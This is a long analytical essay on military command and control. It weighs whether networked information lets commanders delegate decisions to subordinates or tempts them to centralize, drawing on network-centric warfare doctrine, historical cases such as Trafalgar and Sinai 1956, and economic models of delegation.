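Aghion and Tirole's arithmetic covers the case where a network makes the superior better informed, but a network can also inform the subordinate. Suppose the captain looking for a ford can see the neighbouring companies, the vehicles a drone found ten minutes ago and the latest change to the commander's intent. The captain can then find a good course of action with less effort and has less reason to call headquarters. From the late 1990s, a group of American officers and defense analysts argued on these grounds that networks would let commanders delegate more.

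### Network-centric warfare

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out the idea they called network-centric warfare in January 1998 in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute. According to Costanza's *Self-Synchronization, the Future Joint Force and the United States Army's Objective Force* (2003), a networked force shares one picture of the battlefield, decides faster, and can combine the fire of scattered units without first gathering them in one place. The ultimate goal of network-centric warfare is self-synchronization, in which units organize and coordinate themselves from the bottom up. Costanza, then an Army major, judged this feasible for the Army.

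By that October Cebrowski was president of the Naval War College. Route Fifty's *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998) reported on a speech that month in which he criticized commanders for synchronizing complex operations from the top. He thought enterprises on that scale worked best when they organized from the bottom, and predicted that forces would become "vastly more decentralized."

The bottom-up part came from complexity theory, which studies systems, such as economies, where order arises from many local interactions without central direction. The Marine Corps Association's *If Not Synchronization, What?* applies the theory to armed forces. Synchronizing from above suits a machine whose parts move only when pushed from outside, but a military unit consists of people who can think.

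In 2001 the Defense Department gave Congress a more orderly version, which AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, summarizes as a chain of claims. A well-networked force shares information better. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone a common awareness of the situation. Common awareness lets units collaborate and synchronize themselves, which makes missions dramatically more effective. The step from awareness to self-synchronization is the doubtful one, because common awareness also helps a general who wants to direct everything personally.

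### Self-synchronization step by step

Alberts, Garstka and Stein (1999) write in *Network Centric Warfare* that self-synchronization requires at least two units linked by a reliable network, a shared awareness of the situation, a set of rules describing the outcome wanted in various circumstances, and something useful that one unit can do for another.

Their simplest example is supply. Tanks report their fuel and ammunition automatically, so a supply unit can see that a company is running low. The trucks set off before anyone asks, under a rule the units agreed on beforehand. The Navy was already doing something similar with its F-18 aircraft, which reported their remaining fuel and weapons to the carrier. The crew could bring the right weapons up from the magazines early and let the planes with the least fuel land first.

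The same steps would help the company at the collapsed bridge. At ten to six the captain's display shows a ford downstream, an engineer platoon due to use it at half past six, and drone video of an empty valley road. The captain and the platoon leader both know from the battalion's order that somebody has to cover that road by seven. The captain messages the engineers directly, they agree that the company will cross first, and both enter their new plans. The battalion commander sees the change and does not need to intervene. With only the mission order, the captain would have had to report to headquarters and hope that nobody else needed the ford.

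In *Power to the Edge*, Alberts and Hayes (2003) give four conditions for pushing decisions down successfully: a clear and consistent understanding of intent, good information that everyone shares, competence at all levels, and trust in the information, the equipment and one another. They do not assume that decisions should be pushed down where these conditions are missing. A network can supply the information, but the other three are old requirements of mission command, and an army still has to build them slowly.

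Their historical example is Trafalgar in 1805. While the fleet crossed the Atlantic and returned, Nelson repeatedly called his captains to his flagship to discuss his plan to sail straight at the enemy's line and break it into separate fights. Once the battle began, the captains had little or no chance to communicate, but they still supported one another. Several times, a second British ship attacked a large opponent from its other side, which forced the enemy to divide its few trained gunners. The British lost no ships, and the French and Spanish lost about twenty.

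Trafalgar is an odd example for advocates of networks to use, because the captains got their common understanding from conversations beforehand and followed the battle by looking across the water. It is good evidence for the value of intent, competence and trust, and it suggests that a force with enough of these can manage with very little communication.

Self-synchronization can also go wrong when all the equipment works. Dekker (2013), in *Self-Synchronisation in C2 Networks*, simulated units that adjust to their neighbours. At an early stage, neighbouring units had synchronized with each other, but the force as a whole had not. Similarly, the captain and the engineers at the ford might make a sensible bargain that delays an artillery battery waiting behind the engineers.

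Units that know the same facts may still have different priorities. Two companies that both need the only available drone can each see that the other needs it and still ask for it. Steinmetz knew in 1870 which roads belonged to Second Army, so a shared map might not have stopped him from using them.

### A different reason to delegate

Advocates of network-centric warfare base their case for delegation on how much people at the edge of the organization, in contact with the enemy, can now know, whereas the Prussian case relied heavily on what headquarters could not know in time. Alberts, Garstka and Stein expected that commanders of well-informed units could replace detailed orders with broad intent, because people who already understand the situation need less explanation. Shorter orders would also be faster to write and change.

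Proponents of using networks to push decisions down argue that a networked unit keeps adjusting to the common picture and to the commander's intent, both of which can change during the operation. In their view, the unit therefore isn't truly autonomous, although the approach might look like a return to the days of slow messages, when distant commanders acted almost alone.

The older argument for delegation was weakest where units depended on each other. The officer on the spot knew the ground but not what neighbouring units were doing, so delegation became riskier as that dependence grew. If a network also shows that officer the neighbouring units, a commander can delegate some tasks that once needed central timing.

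Subordinates have less protection under the new argument, however. John Paul Jones had his freedom in 1778 because an ocean separated him from his superiors. A captain who has freedom because of good information keeps it only while superiors believe the captain is better placed to decide, and they get information from the same network. If they know as much as the captain, the advocates need another reason for them not to intervene.

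The best argument for this view is that a headquarters can make only so many decisions at once, while many units deciding in parallel can make far more. This would be true even if headquarters saw everything. Alberts, Garstka and Stein cite the traditional rule that one person can manage five subordinates, give or take two, which forces large organizations to add layers that slow everything down. Units that coordinate among themselves need less managing, so senior commanders have more time to look ahead for problems.

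### The early evidence

In 2016 the defense analyst MacKenzie Eaglen told Sprenger of Defense News that the spread of tactical communications had already moved command down to very small units. Singer's witnesses described the opposite. Both accounts could be right if soldiers got more information and more interference at the same time.

Alberts, Garstka and Stein offer more specific cases, starting with the Navy's F-14A fighter. It entered service in 1972 with a radar that gave its crew a much better picture than the F-4's had, but for six years controllers on ships and in other aircraft kept directing the crews as before. During an exercise in 1978, F-14 crews were tracking Australian bombers when a controller on a ship sent them off toward targets that didn't exist, and the bombers got through. The next year the Navy approved "command by negation" for the whole fleet, which let crews attack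 targets at will unless a commander told them otherwise.

The rule did move a decision down. But the crews knew more because of a radar in their own aircraft, not a network, so the case mostly supports the old argument from local knowledge.

A 1998 naval experiment in Korea, Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, fits the theory more closely. Real and simulated forces had to stop hundreds of North Korean boats carrying special operations troops. Army helicopters, Navy patrol planes, gunships and carrier aircraft shared the same picture of the battle and coordinated among themselves. According to Alberts, Garstka and Stein, about a tenth as many attackers got through as under traditional methods, and the defenders finished in half the time.

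That is a large effect, but the task suited the method because every unit had the same goal and the rule for achieving it was simple. The comparison also changed both what the units could see and how they coordinated, so it can't show how much self-synchronization added beyond the benefit of better information. Laboratory comparisons of networked and hierarchical teams can separate the two.

In another of the book's leading examples, the network increased fighting power by moving decisions up or to software, rather than down. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability combines radar data from many ships and aircraft, so that a ship can fire at a missile its own radar hasn't found. In one mode, the air defense commander controls every connected weapon. In the other, software matches weapons to targets, because people can't make so many decisions fast enough. Neither mode gives the choice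 to a ship's captain.

### McChrystal's practice in Iraq

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American special operations forces hunting al-Qaeda in Iraq from 2003 to 2008, made the best-known attempt to share information widely and still leave decisions to small teams. By his own account in the book *Team of Teams*, units and intelligence agencies had been keeping information to themselves, so he opened a daily video conference to thousands of people and exchanged liaison officers with other organizations. Staff used to wake him to approve strikes, but he came to think that he rarely added anything to the decision, and he let teams act on what they learned without asking him.

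He described the commander's part as "eyes on, hands off". This is demanding, because he had to spend hours every day making sure that others understood the whole campaign, then watch them act on that understanding without stepping in. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he was well informed and had the right to decide, but tried to build a reputation for seldom using that right.

The theory may have had little to do with it. AMREL's *Origin of Network-centric Warfare* remarks that someone who had read only McChrystal's essay *It Takes a Network* might think American commanders adopted the idea because al-Qaeda had adopted it first, rather than after years of Pentagon debate.

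It is uncertain how far the practice would transfer to an ordinary army. World Politics Review's *The Re-Enchantment of Network-Centric Warfare* finds that the concept fits smaller wars and the culture of special operations forces but is likely to meet obstacles in conventional wars. McChrystal had experienced, carefully selected people. Many of their raids were also separate enough that one team's mistake didn't ruin another's plan, which isn't true of a division crossing a river. The main account of McChrystal's restraint is also his own, though the people he was watching would be better placed to judge it.

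### Next Generation Command and Control

The U.S. Army is rebuilding its network under the name Next Generation Command and Control. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe a common store of data that many applications can use. It replaces separate systems that made staff officers transfer information by hand. Commanders at every level and in neighboring units are supposed to get at once any information that matters to their missions.

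Photographs with the U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* (2026) show the tools that soldiers at the lowest levels get. At Fort Carson in Colorado, where the 4th Infantry Division is trying the system, a staff sergeant checks operational data on a hand-held device and a corporal uses a digital map to find simulated casualties. In Hawaii, forward observers with the 25th Infantry Division send target data from an observation post instead of reading it out over a radio. The Army's data operations center, which started work on 3 April 2026, finds reliable data sources and connects them to the units that need them, so that division staffs don't have to.

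In an early large trial, Project Convergence Capstone 5, the system sped up communications and operations and improved decisions, according to Matei and Reed. This doesn't show that captains now make any decisions that colonels used to make. For example, a forward observer who can send a request for fire in seconds still has to ask someone else to shoot. The Army promises that the system will give commanders "more, better and faster decisions", but that description would apply equally well to a headquarters that centralized decisions.

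Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane of I Corps and Major General Patrick Ellis of the 4th Infantry Division are two of the system's architects. *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026) describes the system as a set of organizational as well as technological innovations. The organizational changes will matter more for delegation, because the same software can support either centralized or delegated command.

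### What headquarters does with the same picture

Senior commanders can also see a picture that everyone shares. During a 2017 exercise at the Army's training centre in Louisiana, a platoon leader was surprised to find the brigade commander, several levels up, messaging one of the platoon's soldiers directly to ask what he was doing. C4ISRNET's *Will new Army network tech lead to more — or less — micromanagement?* quotes the platoon leader's complaint that commanders see a dot on a map and don't always know what is happening to the people it represents.

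Advocates of networks mostly accept that networks make it easier to centralize command. Alberts and Hayes write that a robust network would let a headquarters centralize command almost completely, and that near-total delegation has been very rare since the telegraph and wireless let senior commanders stay in touch. They describe six styles of command that worked in the twentieth century, from detailed orders on a fixed schedule to virtual autonomy, and think a good network can support any of them. The choice would depend on the quality of the force and the situation. Their research on NATO in the Cold War suggests that habit also matters a lot, since British officers' orders were about a third as long as those of Americans in equivalent commands.

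Even the best-known advocates of this view argue only that networks make it possible to push decisions down, provided that commanders hold back from intervening.

The arithmetic from Aghion and Tirole illustrates how much headquarters could gain by holding back. If headquarters has a 0.8 chance of knowing what to do, but overrules the subordinate in only a quarter of the cases where it knows, it overrules him with probability 0.2. He then works as hard as a lightly watched subordinate and finds the answer himself with probability 0.8. If headquarters also helps whenever he is stuck, the chance that at least one of them knows is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.96, compared with 0.84 when headquarters makes every decision it can. He also makes 64 percent of the decisions from his own knowledge, instead of 4 percent. But he makes the effort only if he believes that headquarters will hold back, and the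 calculation assumes that he doesn't slacken because help is available.

Advocates have three main suggestions for producing this restraint, and one is training. Alberts and Hayes want units to have exercised together successfully across the whole range of missions before anyone relies on self-synchronization. Army officials told C4ISRNET that they were developing doctrine together with the new equipment. Major General Doug Crissman, who headed the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence, said leaders should apply the amount of control each situation needs and that "it's all based on trust." Training probably helps, but it does little about a general's fear of blame. The Army's doctrine also already favoured delegation in 2017, and the brigade commander sent the messages anyway.

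Another approach is to limit what people can see or whom they can contact, as the Pentagon did with drone video in 1999. Matei and Reed admit that a clearer view can tempt leaders to hover over every tactical decision. They propose having AI condense the data coming up from the field and send each unit only what it needs. They cite research finding that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

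This should protect the captain from overload but offers little protection from the colonel, because by design more information goes up than comes down. It also gives up part of the original promise, because the two units can't sort out the ford between themselves if the filter withholds the engineers' plans from the captain as irrelevant. Limiting who may send messages to whom looks more useful for protecting initiative. A brigade commander could still see the soldier's dot but would have to go through the battalion to ask about it.

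The last suggestion is that headquarters should intervene only when events go beyond what its units can handle. Alberts and Hayes describe this style, called selective control, in which headquarters gives units general missions and then watches. They name the modern Israeli system as the best example. But they also report that Israeli forces chose an interventionist approach because they feared losing control in key engagements, which shows how hard it is to keep holding back.

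Command by negation is the most practical of these ideas because it treats a superior's silence as consent. The F-14 crews no longer had to wait for permission or persuade anyone. But a commander with a live feed can still say no whenever he is nervous, so the rule needs something to discourage him. Wilhelm II used the threat of forced retirement, whereas Alberts and Hayes rely on senior commanders to discipline themselves.

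## The view that closer control is sometimes right

Every proposal for restraint depends on the assumption that the subordinate, left alone, would usually make the better decision. Several American officers and scholars doubt that this is generally true. They think mission command suited the slow communications of Moltke's day and that armies now accept it without question, though they don't want detailed command everywhere.

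### Flexive command

In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, a 2017 article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, Hill and Niemi accept delegation as one way to command but reject it as the default. Hill was a professor at the U.S. Army War College and Niemi an Army colonel. They distinguish situational awareness, knowing what is happening, from situational understanding, knowing why it is happening and what to do about it. Awareness is becoming easier to get, because a general far from the battle can see and hear it and can also follow electronic signals that human senses cannot detect. Understanding is still rare, so they would give the decision to whoever understands best and can decide in time. That may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far from it.

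They call this flexive command, and it starts from four questions. How fast do decisions come, and can the force control that pace? How complex are the problems? How much accuracy, detail and time are lost in communication? What would failure mean politically and strategically? Control has to move down to subordinates when the links fail and may move up when they hold, but a good link alone isn't enough reason to move it up. Headquarters should still delegate if it has many operations running at once, or if the decision depends on details that are hard to convey over a network.

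Two examples support opposite approaches, one central direction and the other local initiative. The Apollo 13 astronauts needed an improvised air filter and could not design it themselves, so engineers on the ground designed one for them. In Normandy in 1944, a soldier thought of fitting Sherman tanks with nose-plates that could burst through hedgerows. His local commander let him try it, and the plates became standard after General Omar Bradley heard of them.

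Hill and Niemi also dispute the claim, then in the Army's manual, that military history favours mission command. A Macedonian phalanx or a Roman maniple would have fallen apart if its men had manoeuvred independently, and Gustavus Adolphus won battles by bringing massed musket fire under tighter control. These cases show that mission command is not always best, but they involve soldiers standing shoulder to shoulder, so they are weak evidence for how to command a force spread over a whole province.

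The case for closer control is more persuasive about speed. Fast decisions help only if they are good ones, and Custer was defeated at the Little Bighorn despite having plenty of freedom to make his own. A force can also sometimes slow the fight down, as special operations teams do when they isolate a house before raiding it. The delay from consulting headquarters then does less harm.

Hill and Niemi's last argument is that talent is uneven. Most officers "muddle through", so subordinates with the same intent and the same facts will still choose differently. That variety is useful when nobody knows the answer but harmful when everyone has to act together. A network could let the few brilliant officers decide more. But talent is uneven among generals too, and the same network carries a poor general's judgment just as far. Flexive command also needs someone to judge who understands best, and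 that will usually be the senior officer, who has a stake in the answer. Hill and Niemi admit that flexive command offers few simple prescriptions.

### When the decision belongs higher up

People who favour closer control mostly favour it under particular conditions, of which scarcity is the least controversial. An army never has enough aircraft, drones or heavy rockets for every unit that wants them. Freedman (2019) points out in *Command* that somebody has to allocate them and turn some units down, and that a junior commander who knows the intent perfectly may still be unable to act until a senior one releases air support. A focus paper by the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff endorses mission command but asks higher command to put more effort into setting priorities and allocating resources.

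In the Second World War, the Allies centralized control heavily by massing their artillery at the level of armies and army groups. In Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider*, the sociologist Anthony King gives an example of the drawbacks. South of Caen in July 1944, a Canadian division halted to wait for air and artillery support although the line in front of it was open, which amazed the German commander Kurt Meyer. King still thinks massing artillery made the Allies superior in the campaigns that mattered. It probably helped, but the Allies also had far more guns and shells.

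Long-range weapons create a different problem, because their effects cross the boundaries between units. According to King's *The Twenty-First Century General* (2018), a division held a front of about 15 kilometres by the end of the Cold War. A rocket that flies 70 kilometres could cross several such fronts, pass through airspace full of friendly aircraft, and land near another unit's troops. The battery commander may understand the local fight completely and still not know where those aircraft and troops are.

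The Army historian Crane (2017), in *Mission Command and Multi-Domain Battle Don’t Mix*, extends this to whole campaigns. Against an enemy with modern missiles, jammers and air defences, a force must open short windows of superiority in the air, at sea and in cyberspace, and exploit them in a set order. A unit that improvises could waste a window that others spent days preparing. Crane feared that the "disciplined disobedience" the Army's chief of staff promoted would be disastrous in such a battle. The Army has since built its doctrine around operations of this kind and kept mission command, so it evidently thought the two compatible.

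Some decisions also have consequences far beyond the battlefield. During the naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, one captain's mistake could have started a nuclear war, and Hill and Niemi call it naive to expect superiors to stay out of such decisions. Freedman adds that precise weapons have made democracies less tolerant of civilian deaths. An officer on the spot may know what a strike will do to a building but not what a foreign government will conclude from it. This is a strong reason to require higher approval for a few kinds of act, such as firing on a ship or bombing near a hospital, but not for decisions such as where a platoon digs in.

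The remaining case for closer control is when subordinates are inexperienced. General William DePuy, who oversaw the Army's new doctrine in the 1970s, had concluded from his wars that the battlefield was terrifying and that soldiers worked best with very specific orders. In a 1986 interview that Crane cites, DePuy dismissed much of the talk about always giving subordinates freedom as "absolute non-stop rubbish". The Germans had impressed him by how constantly they communicated in combat. But he accepted that initiative is vital once the plan has failed and the radios have stopped working. Fox (2017), in *Cutting Our Feet to Fit the Shoes*, thinks the problem goes beyond inexperience, and that mission command never took hold because nobody had adapted it to the American army's conditions and culture.

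Crane also complains that officers judge initiative by its results. General Heinz Guderian became a model for later generations after he stretched an order for a "reconnaissance in force" in May 1940. Mutaguchi Renya took similar liberties in his 1944 drive from Burma into India, but he lost disastrously and is cited as a warning. The most useful criticism of the method would therefore come from a commander who gave his subordinates great freedom and won.

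### Sinai, 1956

Moshe Dayan comes close to this view. He was chief of staff of the Israeli army in 1956, when Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal and closed the port of Eilat by blockading the Straits of Tiran (Pressfield 2011). Israel planned its attack with Britain and France. According to Eric Hammel, the attack began on 29 October, when Israel dropped a parachute battalion of 395 men near the Mitla Pass, far behind the Egyptian lines.

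Dayan said he could point to the canal on a map and give a unit commander his target and axis of advance. The commander was not to ask for more men, arms or vehicles during the fighting, because there were none left to send. He was to keep reporting his progress and reach the canal within 48 hours.

These orders left the method almost entirely to the brigades and gave Dayan almost no way to influence the battle. At one point a brigade stood and watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later wrote that with so much improvisation and no strong controlling hand, "our capacity for misadventure" was limitless, and that brigade commanders with such independence had failed to coordinate their movements. Time's reviewer reported that Dayan's frankness about the army's errors infuriated many Israelis. His account is fairly credible, because a victorious commander had little to gain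 by inventing such errors.

The harm these errors did is harder to judge. Israel overran most of the Sinai in about a week, and tighter control might have prevented the confusion but slowed the advance. The idle brigade was still a clear failure, and a headquarters with a working radio and the authority to intervene could have corrected it in minutes.

Defenders of mission command can answer that Dayan's orders were poor mission orders, since a proper one includes the minimum coordination that neighbouring units need. That's true, but if every failure counts as a misuse of the doctrine, no evidence could count against it. A better answer is that Dayan had cut off communication in both directions. The brigades had a target and a deadline but little information about each other, and he had told them not to ask for help.

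King (2017) writes in *Mission Command 2.0* that simple delegation served the Israeli army well in conventional wars until 1973 but became inadequate later, in Lebanon, the West Bank and Gaza. Officers with too little professional education acted on their own understanding rather than on the mission, so the army lost faith in them and turned to extreme centralization. Dayan's account suggests that the coordination problem already existed in 1956, but that the army could tolerate it because its opponent was weak.

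### King's collective command

In *Command in the Twenty-First Century*, the opening chapter of *Command*, King (2019) argues that Western armies have changed how they command without quite noticing. King studies divisions, formations of roughly 20,000 troops. From 1914 to about 1991, their battles were enormous but fairly simple, and one general with a small staff could make the important decisions. In 2003, the enemy attacked the 1st Marine Division along the whole 90 miles of its column as it advanced on Baghdad. A modern division also has to fit aircraft, cyber operations, allies and politics into its plans. Freedman puts an American divisional headquarters at up to 400 people, ten times the number in the Second World War.

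No general can make that many decisions, so commanders now share them with deputies, staff and subordinates. King calls this collective command. Authority moves down, as in older mission command, but the people who receive it have less freedom than their predecessors did. They must align each choice with the units above and beside them and rehearse how they will use their initiative. American and British staffs do this partly through "decision point tactics", in which they list the decisions a commander may face and prepare for each.

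A battalion working this way would have asked the night before what to do if the stone bridge was down, picked a ford, and cleared it with the engineers. The captain could then act at ten to six without calling anyone, but would be choosing from options the whole battalion had already worked through. This is closer control than Moltke had in mind, though it doesn't require a colonel to watch a screen.

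Several generals whom King interviewed hated the idea of collective command. James Mattis, who led the 1st Marine Division in 2003 and is one of King's two main examples in *Mission Command 2.0*, objected to making decisions "in boards" because the enemy would outmaneuver them. The British general Sir Rupert Smith accepted that King might be describing something real, but thought it shouldn't be happening. Freedman asks how collective command differs from ordinary delegation by a general who listens, and worries that nobody will answer for mistakes if everyone shares the decision.

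Freedman seems right about the label, because one person still carries the responsibility. But King's observation that initiative now needs rehearsal and alignment doesn't depend on it. The evidence for a historic change is weaker, and King concedes that his two main cases, Mattis and McChrystal, cannot prove one.

A need for coordination does not automatically favour control by headquarters either. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek model a firm whose two division managers know their own local conditions and must also fit their decisions together. As coordination becomes more important, the managers communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters. Each needs the other to have accurate information, but has a reason to exaggerate to a boss who will set one policy for both. Decentralization can therefore perform better than centralization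 even when coordination is very important.

### A rule for when to delegate

A short formula can express the trade-off. Suppose a captain's company is holding a road and somebody must choose when it should pull back. If it leaves too early, the enemy gets through, and if it leaves too late, the enemy cuts it off. Let the loss be the square of the error in hours, so a three-hour error is nine times as bad as a one-hour error.

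The captain can see the road and knows which departure time is best for the battalion. But he cares more about his own soldiers than the battalion commander does, so he would leave *b* hours earlier than she would want. If she delegates the decision, the error is always *b* and the loss is *b*².

If she decides herself, she doesn't know the best hour exactly. Her best choice is the average of the possibilities as she sees them, and her expected loss is then the variance of the true hour around that average. Call this *v*, her remaining uncertainty. Referring the decision upward also takes time, which adds a cost *d*. She should therefore delegate when

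*b*² < *v* + *d*.

Take *b* = 2 and *d* = 0.5. Delegating always costs 4.

| Commander's uncertainty (*v*) | Loss if she decides (*v* + *d*) | Loss if the captain decides (*b*²) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.5 | 4 | Delegate |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | Keep the decision |

When *v* = 9, her estimate is typically off by about three hours. A drone feed that cuts *v* to 3 reduces the error to about an hour and three-quarters, which is enough to reverse the answer even though the captain is no less competent or loyal than before. This is the strongest form of the claim that mission command belongs to an older technology.

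The commander could also ask the captain for the best hour and then decide herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with delegation. Suppose the best hour is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ten-hour window, and the captain wants to leave one hour early. If she believed his reports, he would name a time an hour too soon. She would learn to add an hour, and he would learn to subtract another. In the standard model that Dessein builds on, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the best hour lies in the first seven hours or the last three. Her average loss is then about 3.1, compared with 8.3 if she hears nothing and 1 if she lets him choose.

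Dessein finds that, in general, a superior should delegate a decision rather than ask her subordinate for information and decide herself, as long as their aims don't conflict too much relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto also usually leaves her worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. Command by negation carries this risk, because a captain who expects a veto may propose what will pass instead of what is best.

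People are often more honest than this theory assumes. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers could either choose a project after hearing from a better-informed worker or let the worker choose from a list. Managers often kept the decision, and this worked better than the simplest predictions suggested because workers mostly told the truth when their interests matched the managers' and distorted it mainly when they didn't. Managers who did delegate shortened the list as the chance of conflict rose. A mission order can limit choices in the same way, for example by letting a captain decide when to withdraw but forbidding withdrawal before noon.

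The gap in aims, *b*, can also change. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026), a theory paper, treats training, culture and screening as ways for a superior to shrink it. If long practice together cut *b* from 2 to 1.5, the loss from delegating would be 2.25, and the commander with the drone feed should hand the decision back. In these terms, the Prussian habit of studying maps with one's seniors was a way to reduce *b*.

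### The defenders' reply

Defenders of mission command can accept the formula but dispute the numbers put into it. They argue that commanders overestimate how far *v* has fallen. If a commander thinks the drone feed has cut it to 3 but the true figure is 6, she keeps a decision with a loss of 6.5 when delegating it would have reduced the loss to 4. Nothing alerts her to the mistake, just as nothing alerted the generals who misread their screens during Anaconda and the invasion of Iraq. Hill and Niemi quote the defenders' claim that no command technology has ever overcome the fog of war, and reply that the claim should add "yet". Their reply is fair about future technology, but a commander has to decide with today's sensors.

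The delay may also be longer than it appears, because the formula covers only one decision, while a headquarters has a queue of them. According to McChrystal, his teams sometimes missed a brief chance to strike while waiting for his approval.

Links also tend to fail when a force most needs them, because the enemy chooses when to jam, as both sides have done in Ukraine. Suppose that when the link is down, the company has to follow an order based on the old picture, with the same loss of 9.5 as before. Central control then loses its advantage in the example if the link fails more than one time in twelve. This is awkward for advocates of choreographed battle, because Crane himself expects the enemy who makes such precise timing necessary to attack satellites, radios and computer networks as well.

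Under flexive command, headquarters makes the decision while the link works, and the captain takes over when it fails. If the link fails one time in five, the average loss is 3.6, compared with 4 if headquarters always delegates.

But officers who don't use their initiative in calm periods may lack it in a crisis. In the example, the advantage of switching disappears if lack of practice adds more than 2 to the loss whenever the captain takes over, as it would if his estimate of the best hour were typically off by about an hour and a half. A commander may therefore do well to delegate some decisions that she could make slightly better herself, to keep her captains in practice. Hill and Niemi accept the need to train officers for isolation, but in their four questions they consider each decision separately and leave out its effect on the next one.

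## Do connected commanders intervene more?

Critics of networks expect a commander with a live link to take over more of her subordinates' decisions, and advocates hope she will take over fewer. Evidence from beyond single battles gives some support to both. Links that make it easier to talk to headquarters seem to move decisions there, while equipment that informs the person on the spot seems to leave decisions with that person. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from scoring historical events, surveying officers and watching headquarters at work. None of the main studies compares how often commanders intervened in similar units with and without a live link.

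Complaints about micromanagement are a poor substitute for such a count. In *Mission Command: Elasticity, Equilibrium, Culture, and Intent*, the Canadian defence scientist Stewart (2006) separates direction, the orders a subordinate gets, from supervision, how closely headquarters monitors the work and how often it asks about it. Stewart suspects that officers who feel micromanaged are more often reacting to constant requests for information than to orders. The brigade commander who messaged a soldier in Louisiana to ask what he was doing was supervising the soldier but took no decision away from anyone. A network could therefore irritate subordinates a great deal without moving any decisions to a higher level of command.

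Stewart also collected examples from officers of several countries. In exercises with newly digitized formations, commanders who liked to delegate used the equipment to explain their intent, while those inclined to micromanage used it to do so. This matches Friedman and Garard's view that information technology strengthens existing habits. If they are right, the average level of intervention across many units might hardly change even if some captains lost most of their freedom. Stewart calls his examples anecdotal, and they don't show how many commanders fall into each group.

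### Four technologies, 1989 to 1993

*Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) is the most direct attempt to trace the effect over several years. It examines American troops at battalion level and below in a period that includes the 1991 Gulf War, and focuses on four kinds of equipment. GPS receivers let units navigate where there were no landmarks, and thermal and night-vision sights let them fight around the clock. SINCGARS, a new family of frequency-hopping radios, kept units in continuous contact. JSTARS, a surveillance system, gave commanders a nearly live picture of enemy positions.

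The three researchers treated selected doctrines, technical advances and named operations as key events. They scored each event −1, 0 or +1 for doctrine and for practice in operations, and kept running totals of the scores. In an invented example, four events with practice scores of +1, +1, 0 and −1 would give running totals of 1, 2, 2 and 1. A rising total means that events are favouring the principles of mission command.

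Tactical equipment mostly supported the principles of mission command, while network-level systems were associated with lower trust between levels of command. The radios had mixed effects, because continuous contact also made superiors expect units to be available and to answer.

A plausible reason for this pattern is that headquarters gained access to soldiers' positions. In 1991, a GPS receiver showed its position only to the soldier holding it, which could help a captain act alone. By the next decade, Blue Force Tracker combined the same kind of position data with a link to headquarters, so a distant colonel could use it to watch the captain.

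The scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Each is a judgment, and a minor change counts as much as a major one. The total also depends on how the researchers divide history into events. In the invented example, splitting the one negative event into two would lower the final total from 1 to 0. Berntsen and colleagues also apply the seven principles of the 2019 manual to an army that had not yet adopted them as a set.

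Their interpretation of doctrine is less convincing than their interpretation of the equipment. They see the 1993 edition of the manual *Operations* as a possible correction after those years, partly because it defined commander's intent. But the manual had included the idea of intent since 1982, so the 1993 wording may owe as much to a longer development as to the Gulf War. The study is careful expert judgment about one army over five years, and it can't show what that army would have done without the equipment.

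### What officers report

The U.S. Army has regularly surveyed its leaders since 2005 in a series called CASAL. In 2011, the Center for Army Leadership received answers from more than 16,800 uniformed leaders and 2,900 civilians. The response rate was 17.8 percent, and about one in seven respondents was deployed at the time. Respondents rated their leaders well overall and reported high trust that those leaders would put the mission and the organization ahead of themselves.

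That counts against the idea that networks had destroyed trust by then, because the Army had already spent years fighting under drones and trackers. But an officer can believe his colonel is unselfish and still wish the colonel would leave him alone. The low response rate is also a problem, since people fed up with their superiors may be either more likely or less likely than others to reply.

Later surveys by the Center for Army Leadership came closer to the question. Its 2013 findings (Center for Army Leadership, 2014) were based on 27,605 people, including 21,956 sergeants through colonels, and added coverage of mission command and trust within units. The 2015 survey of military leaders included both subjects, and *CASAL Survey of Army Leadership Civilian Findings 2016* (2017) covered mission command, trust and counterproductive leadership.

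Even a large, well-run survey of this kind can't isolate the effect of a network. The series started two years after the invasion of Iraq, so it has no baseline from before live video and tracking spread. It was designed to track attitudes toward leadership and leader development, not to compare brigades with and without a particular system. A change in ratings for delegation could as easily come from a new manual, the end of a war or different generals.

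The 1984 survey that Nelsen used predates all this equipment, and it gave a gloomy view of a bold officer's prospects. Many members of the institution already considered it hostile to initiative before the networks arrived.

*Mission Command in a Modern Military Context* (Nilsson, 2021), a survey of Swedish Army officers, describes the practice of mission command today as far from straightforward. Sweden's army has had a very different recent history from America's, which suggests that the difficulty is not peculiar to the Americans. But the finding rests on officers' perceptions, which may reflect being supervised as much as having decisions taken away from them.

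### Orders and headquarters in the British Army

A British review of the 2003 invasion of Iraq supposedly found that orders were more detailed than those of twenty years earlier. The claim is plausible but second-hand, and testing it would require matched sets of orders from both periods. The best-documented testimony comes from Jim Storr, the theorist whose argument about information and staff size McMullen used. Storr spent a year observing command posts for a British government research agency and kept observing them informally for more than a decade.

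Storr (2015), in *Ten Years Observing Command And Control*, reports that many headquarters had more than doubled in size since about 2003, and that their orders had become longer and harder to understand. In the 1980s many Western headquarters had no photocopier, which made orders of more than a few pages impractical. During the Falklands war of 1982 the force had to send its messages by Morse code, so staff officers thought hard about what a subordinate needed to know. Digital systems later let staff officers paste in whatever the headquarters above had sent. Storr contrasts the longer orders with the initiating order for the Normandy landings, which ran to about a dozen pages.

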